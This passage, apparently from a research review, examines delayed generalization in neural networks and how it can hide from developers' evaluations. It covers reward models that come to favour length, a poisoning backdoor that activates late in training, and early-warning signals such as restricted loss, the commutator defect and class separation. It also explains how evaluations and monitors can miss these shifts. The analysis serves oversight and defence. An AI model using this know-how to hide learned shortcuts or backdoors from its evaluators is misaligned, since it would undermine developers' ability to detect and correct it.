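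In the two-feature example, suppose the weaker model picks the better answer 90 percent of the time when that answer is longer but only 40 percent when it is shorter. The strong model already represents quality clearly and length half as strongly. At the first training step, quality affects the strong model's scores about 3.5 times as much as length does, so it ranks every pair correctly. With more training, it also learns the weaker model's mistakes. Eventually, length affects its scores more than quality does (1.30 versus 0.90), and it always picks the longer answer.

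The model's accuracy on the true labels falls from 100 to 80 percent, while its agreement with the supervisor on held-out pairs rises from 80 to 84 percent. A developer with only the supervisor's labels would think the model was improving. Stopping early would help, as it does with many unlearnable data sets.

A small change to the example delays generalization instead. Suppose the raters ignore length, as in the first case in the table of weights, but the model represents length twice as strongly as quality. At first, length affects the model's scores 2.4 times as much as quality does, and the model always picks the longer answer. Later, the weight on length disappears and the model ranks every pair correctly. With unlimited data there would be no grokking gap, and the model's accuracy on the raters' labels would rise from 68 to 80 percent. A developer who stopped training too soon would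 still have a model that rewards length.

Both results are calculations for a model with two weights. To find out which is more common in real reward models, researchers would need to save copies throughout training and test them on pairs where quality and style conflict, using labels they trust. Wang and colleagues had suitable pairs in RM-Bench, but their main results give accuracy only at the end of training.

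## When evaluation would miss a delayed shift

The main objection to worrying about delayed generalization is that anyone who tests the model will notice the delay, because held-out accuracy stays poor while it lasts. The delay wastes computing time and may lead a developer to abandon a good data set, but it does not hide anything.

The developer could still miss a late change in the model's behaviour if they test the model only on the training data, if the held-out data share a spurious feature with the training data, if training continues after the test, or if the model learns an unwanted rule late.

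### Checking only the training data

Training accuracy is near 100 percent both before and after the model learns the rule, so a developer who looks only at that number will miss the shift. Duplicates can hide it in much the same way from a developer who does use held-out data. Suppose a pipeline stores some requests twice and gives each copy its own random session code. A search for identical records will not find the copies, and some requests will end up in both the training and the held-out data. If 60 percent of the held-out requests are copies of training requests, a classifier that has memorized the text of its training requests and guesses on the rest will score about 80 percent on two equally common labels.

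The training data can also serve as a test. In the thirty-digit task of Pearce and colleagues, a tester could keep the label and first three digits of each training string and replace the other 27 digits with new random ones. A network that had learned the rule would still get every string right, while one that had memorized the strings by their irrelevant digits should fall to about chance. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to give every training request a new session code. This test requires no new labels, but passing it shows only that the classifier ignores the fields that changed, and the classifier may still have memorized the requests themselves.

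### Held-out data with the same spurious feature

In parity experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a spurious function was right 90 percent of the time. When a network moved from that function to the core function, its accuracy on data from the same source as its training data rose by only 10 points. On balanced data, the same change would raise its accuracy from 50 to 100 percent.

The shift is harder to detect when the irrelevant feature correlates more strongly with the correct label. If the two agree on 99 percent of examples, held-out accuracy rises by only one point when the model shifts. A held-out set of 200 examples would have about a 13 percent chance of containing no exceptions, and the developer would then see a perfect score before and after the shift.

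Shuffling a suspected field, such as a session code, between held-out records would reveal the model's reliance on it. Each record keeps its text and label but receives another record's code. If the two labels are equally common, a model that relies entirely on the code falls to 50 percent accuracy, while a model that has learned the intended rule is unaffected. The tester should shuffle suspected fields together as well as one at a time, because two fields may carry the same information and the model can use either.

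Shuffling works for a field that can be changed without changing the right answer. Length and tone are harder to test, because changing them means rewriting the text. For those features, a tester needs pairs in which the feature and the intended rule point to different answers, or ties like the ones Moya and colleagues used in training. If nobody suspects the feature, the best way to find it is probably to test on data from a different source, where the correlation may be absent.

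### Training that continues after the test

A test result describes one checkpoint. If a developer tests a model during the delay and releases it after further training, the released model may have abilities that the test did not find. In the GPT-4.1 experiment with random digits, for example, some runs generalized only in the second epoch.

A model can also lose an ability, as in the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, could continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In the 70-million-weight version, the score of the internal component responsible for this copying fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

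Accuracy can also swing back and forth. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu trained small transformers on 50 strings of parentheses to predict how deeply each position was nested. At the highest learning rate, test accuracy crossed 98 percent 80 to 87 times during training. One run first reached 98 percent at step 900 but did not stay there for three tests in a row until step 11,900. A single test of that model at step 900 would have badly misled a developer.

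The remedy is to test the exact weights that will be released and to repeat the tests after every update, however short. An evaluation report should also state which checkpoint the testers used, since otherwise readers can't tell whether the result applies to the released model.

### A late rule that nobody wanted

A model may learn the intended rule first and the mistakes in its labels later, as in the two-feature example with a weaker supervisor. When the model learns the mistakes, the evaluator sees a small improvement, and testing on more held-out labels from the same supervisor would only show the same improvement.

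Poisoned behaviour can also appear late, as it did with the James Bond trigger in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Even an evaluator who knew the trigger might have concluded after testing the model at two epochs that the attack had mostly failed.

To expose a change like this, developers need some labels they trust more than the training labels, preferably on cases where the intended rule and a likely shortcut disagree. It would also help to run two checkpoints on the same unlabelled inputs and read the cases where their answers differ. Even if both checkpoints answer 90 percent of the same yes-or-no questions correctly, they can disagree on as many as 20 percent of them. The comparison finds a backdoor only if some inputs contain the trigger.

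### How the test set changes the delay

Whether a delay is visible can depend on what the test set contains. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue that grokking comes from a mismatch between training and test data. They built an artificial data set with four classes, each made of two equally distant subclasses, and reduced the number of training examples from some subclasses. Test accuracy stayed on a plateau when they removed those subclasses completely, but the networks generalized late when they included as little as 1 percent of the usual number of examples.

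In a second data set, each class had ten subclasses that lay close together. Networks trained on this data generalized late even when some subclasses were missing from training, apparently because neighbouring subclasses contained enough information about the missing ones.

The researchers varied the training sample and kept a fixed test set of 10,000 examples. The same reasoning suggests that a different test set would have shown a different delay. Suppose each class has two subclasses, and the training data contain 100 times as many examples of one as of the other. Suppose also that the network has at first learned only the common subclasses and picks at random among the four classes for the rest. The table gives its accuracy on two test sets.

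| Test set | Before it learns the rare subclasses | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both subclasses equally common | 62.5% | 100% |
| Same proportions as the training data | 99.3% | 100% |

A developer sees a large, late jump on the balanced test set but almost no change on the matched set. Ordinary held-out data resemble the matched set, so if a rare kind of harmful request makes up 1 percent of the data, the developer needs a separate score for it.

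These experiments do not show that a mismatch alone can cause grokking, because Carvalho and colleagues also multiplied all the starting weights by 8, and large starting weights are known to delay generalization. The mismatch may only make an existing delay longer or easier to see.

The test accuracy chosen as the target can also determine whether a run counts as late generalization or permanent failure. Gning and Dohmatob define grokking relative to such a target. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and a weight decay of 0.0005, their formulas predict that a model passes 60 percent test accuracy after about 5,700 time units but never reaches 95 percent.

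Xu reports a similar effect in real training runs. With the same settings and random seeds, three networks trained on parentheses grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 if grokking means reaching 98 percent in three tests in a row, but at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000 if it means reaching 95 percent once. Published delays are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same definition.

### Measuring the rule as it forms

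Because accuracy can stay flat while a model is changing, researchers have looked for progress measures, which are quantities that reveal the generalizing solution before held-out accuracy rises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, notes that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. This helps explain a transition that has already happened, but a developer who wants advance warning does not yet have the finished model to analyze.

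Restricted loss, introduced in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, is the best-known example. It keeps only the part of the model's output that fits the intended rule and measures how well that part alone predicts held-out labels. Lin and Wang applied it to a task in which a network sees two numbers from 0 to 47 and reports whether both are odd or both are even. They calculated it in three steps:

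1. Compute the network's output for all 2,304 pairs and arrange the results in a 48-by-48 grid.
2. Keep the average output and the part of the grid that matches a checkerboard, which is the pattern the rule produces.
3. Calculate the test loss from what remains.

If memorized answers were hiding a partly formed rule, restricted loss would fall well before ordinary test loss. In the four runs examined, it fell only about 50 epochs earlier, after a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs. Two measures based on the work of Barak and colleagues gave no better warning. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early in training, and the rule's pattern appeared in the last hidden layer only around the time test loss fell.

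This result conflicts with the experiments on modular addition, in which the generalizing mechanism grew gradually during the plateau. Differences between the tasks probably explain the conflict, so a progress measure's success on one task is little reason to trust it on another. Lin and Wang also selected only runs with a long plateau and a quick rise, which were 105 of 1,000. Gradual progress may be easier to see in the rest.

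They did find an earlier change by disturbing training. They saved the complete state of a run, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and continued training to see whether the network generalized earlier or later than it otherwise would have. Early in the plateau, the size of the disturbance had no consistent effect. Starting about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed run reached 90 percent test accuracy, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalize earlier, and larger decreases made it generalize later.

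This is good evidence that something changes inside the network long before accuracy does, but it cannot serve as an early warning, because the researchers have to train each disturbed copy until it generalizes to measure how the disturbance shifts the time of generalization. One run required 3,310 copies.

### Looking in the right coordinates

A progress measure can also fail because the researcher describes the network's activity in an unsuitable way. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied networks that multiply modulo a prime. He recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded to each possible answer, then counted how many units followed the same wave pattern under a given ordering of the answers. One ordering, in which each answer is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, turns multiplication into addition, so a regular pattern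 in the network looks like a regular wave.

In 59 of 60 networks, the measure reached its threshold and stayed there earlier with this order than with the natural order or random orders. For modulus 97, it did this in 19 runs, 17 of them before grokking, compared with only 1 of 11 with the natural order. The networks and their activity were identical, so a flat reading may mean only that the researcher listed the answers in the wrong order. For a judgement such as "this answer is medically accurate", nobody knows the right order.

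Sivasankar also withdrew his earlier claims that the signal causes grokking and predicts it. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorized its training data first, and on average memorization preceded grokking by more steps than the signal did. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore look like an early warning. The signal's timing also barely predicted when a particular network would grok, with a correlation of 0.18.

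*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes measures that reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and group composition without using the structure of those tasks. These measures are harder to connect to the specific rule the network is learning, which is a serious drawback for oversight data because the developer needs to know which rule is forming.

### Signals from the training process

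Several other measures also don't need the rule. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 400 steps of training loss in transformers learning modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Across these combinations, the strength of early oscillations in the loss resembled the pattern of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The method takes little compute because it needs only those early steps. But it indicates whether a network will generalize, not when, and the researchers counted any generalization as grokking, even without a long delay. They also found that large learning rates can strengthen the oscillations without leading to generalization.

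A newer signal, the commutator defect, measures whether the order of two training updates matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, describes the calculation. Take one copy of the network and update it on batch A and then on batch B. Take a second copy and update it on B and then on A. The defect is the distance between the two sets of weights, adjusted for the size of the updates:

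D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights of the two copies, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. If the loss changed at a constant rate in every direction, the order of the batches would not matter and D would be zero. A large D means the first update substantially changes the second. Computing D does not require held-out labels or knowledge of the rule.

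Xu counts an alarm when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. In 12 runs on modular arithmetic, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 percent. On two other operations, the networks never generalized, but the defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its early level. In the runs that grokked, it eventually rose to more than 500 times its early level, so the two groups are easy to separate afterwards, but their curves overlap while the developer is still waiting.

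The alarm also gives little indication of when grokking will happen. It came at step 200 in all three networks trained on parentheses, but by the stricter definition they grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. On SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, one network grokked without any alarm.

For SCAN, Xu fitted a formula to the warning time:

warning time = 0.149 · t^1.18

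where t is the step at which the network groks. The formula fits the 11 runs well, but it cannot hold for long ones. Above about 39,000 steps, it gives a warning time longer than the whole run, so the alarm would have to come before training began.

The paper also reports no false positives among six control runs, but it counted whether the network grokked in those runs, not whether the alarm went off. A developer needs to know how often the alarm goes off in runs that never generalize, and the results for the two arithmetic operations suggest that this may happen often.

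### Separation between classes

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well the network's internal representations separate the classes, using activations from the last layer before the output on held-out examples. It divides the average squared distance between class centres by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. The ratio rises as examples of the same class cluster together and different classes move apart.

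The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, it went off 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average) before validation accuracy reached 95 percent. A fall in the size of the weights, another popular signal, came about 450 steps too late. A third signal, based on slow changes in the gradient, came more than 1,800 steps early in three runs and thousands of steps late in four others.

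Part of the 950 steps may be the time accuracy took to climb to 95 percent. A developer watching validation accuracy would have noticed the climb before it reached that mark. Lin and Wang used a stricter comparison, measuring the lead from when test loss began to fall, which may be one reason their leads were so short. The fixed reference point at step 3,000 is also a problem, because a developer with a new task does not know whether the model will still be memorizing then.

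A developer can measure class separation without knowing the rule, but the held-out labels must reflect that rule. If all the unsafe messages in the held-out data lack capitals, a classifier that detects missing capitals will separate the classes very well, and the ratio will rise for the wrong reason. A developer could reduce this risk by randomizing the suspected feature and then calculating the ratio, because any separation that remains cannot come from that feature.

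### Forecasts with a false-alarm rate

Most of these studies report that a signal came before a transition. Howe argues that a useful forecast should also include the transition's expected timing and an uncertainty range, and should be tested on runs with no transition. The main experiment concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A model that has read "Harry Potter" once can use induction to predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". The component that does this depends on another that attends to the previous token and usually forms first.

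Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token component crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the runs crossed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed induction. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

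Howe then committed to a rule that predicts induction 825 to 1,125 steps after the component crosses the threshold, and tested it on new runs. The rule was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But it would have failed at other learning rates, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap. A rule based on a ratio worked better. Induction came at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appeared, and a range around this ratio covered all five runs in a further test.

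To measure false alarms, Howe created runs in which induction could not develop, either by removing all repetition from the text or by using only one layer. At first, the signal produced no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The previous-token component formed in all ten runs that could not develop induction, and the signal gave a false alarm in each.

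Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Altogether, alarms suited to the language produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but that is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

Forecasting grokking itself was harder. Howe reanalysed 466 earlier runs on handwritten digits or modular arithmetic. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, but it lost that advantage when the researcher changed the training method. In arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5 percent, because some networks showed strong signs of progress but never generalized. Another measure appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a new test showed that it was mostly detecting the researcher's own changes to training.

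The failure after a change in training method is especially relevant to an attack because adding irrelevant features also changes the training conditions. A monitor that a developer calibrated on clean data might therefore fail once an attacker adds those features.

### Knowledge and scale

The table compares what each measure requires and the largest models in these tests.

| Measure | Must the developer know the intended rule? | What else it requires | Largest models tested |
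|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss, in Lin and Wang | Yes | Outputs for all possible inputs | Four hidden layers of 128 units |
| Shared wave patterns, in Sivasankar | Its mathematical structure | A suitable order for the answers | Two-layer transformers |
| Early loss oscillations, in Notsawo and colleagues | No | Other runs for comparison | About 400,000 weights |
| Commutator defect, in Xu | No | Extra updates on training batches | About 1.5 million weights |
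| Class separation, in Golwala | No | Held-out labels that reflect the rule | Transformers with up to four layers |
| Previous-token signal, in Howe | No, but must know which component forms first | Runs that cannot develop the ability | Public models with up to about a billion weights |

Of the signals here, only the previous-token signal has been tested beyond small models, and that evidence is limited. The previous-token component formed before induction in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models. One OLMo model had the component after a billion tokens but could not yet copy. However, all five Pythia models that Howe tested developed induction at about the same point, roughly 2.1 billion tokens, so they could not show whether the method predicts differences between individual runs.

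For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows which component forms first. Developers of the largest models also usually have only one training run, with no comparison run in which the ability cannot develop. A comparison run is easier to create for oversight data, because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. If the intended rule is to prefer the medically accurate answer, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on pairs in which both answers are equally accurate, so that the labels reflect only irrelevant features such as length and tone. An alarm that goes off in that run is not detecting the intended rule.
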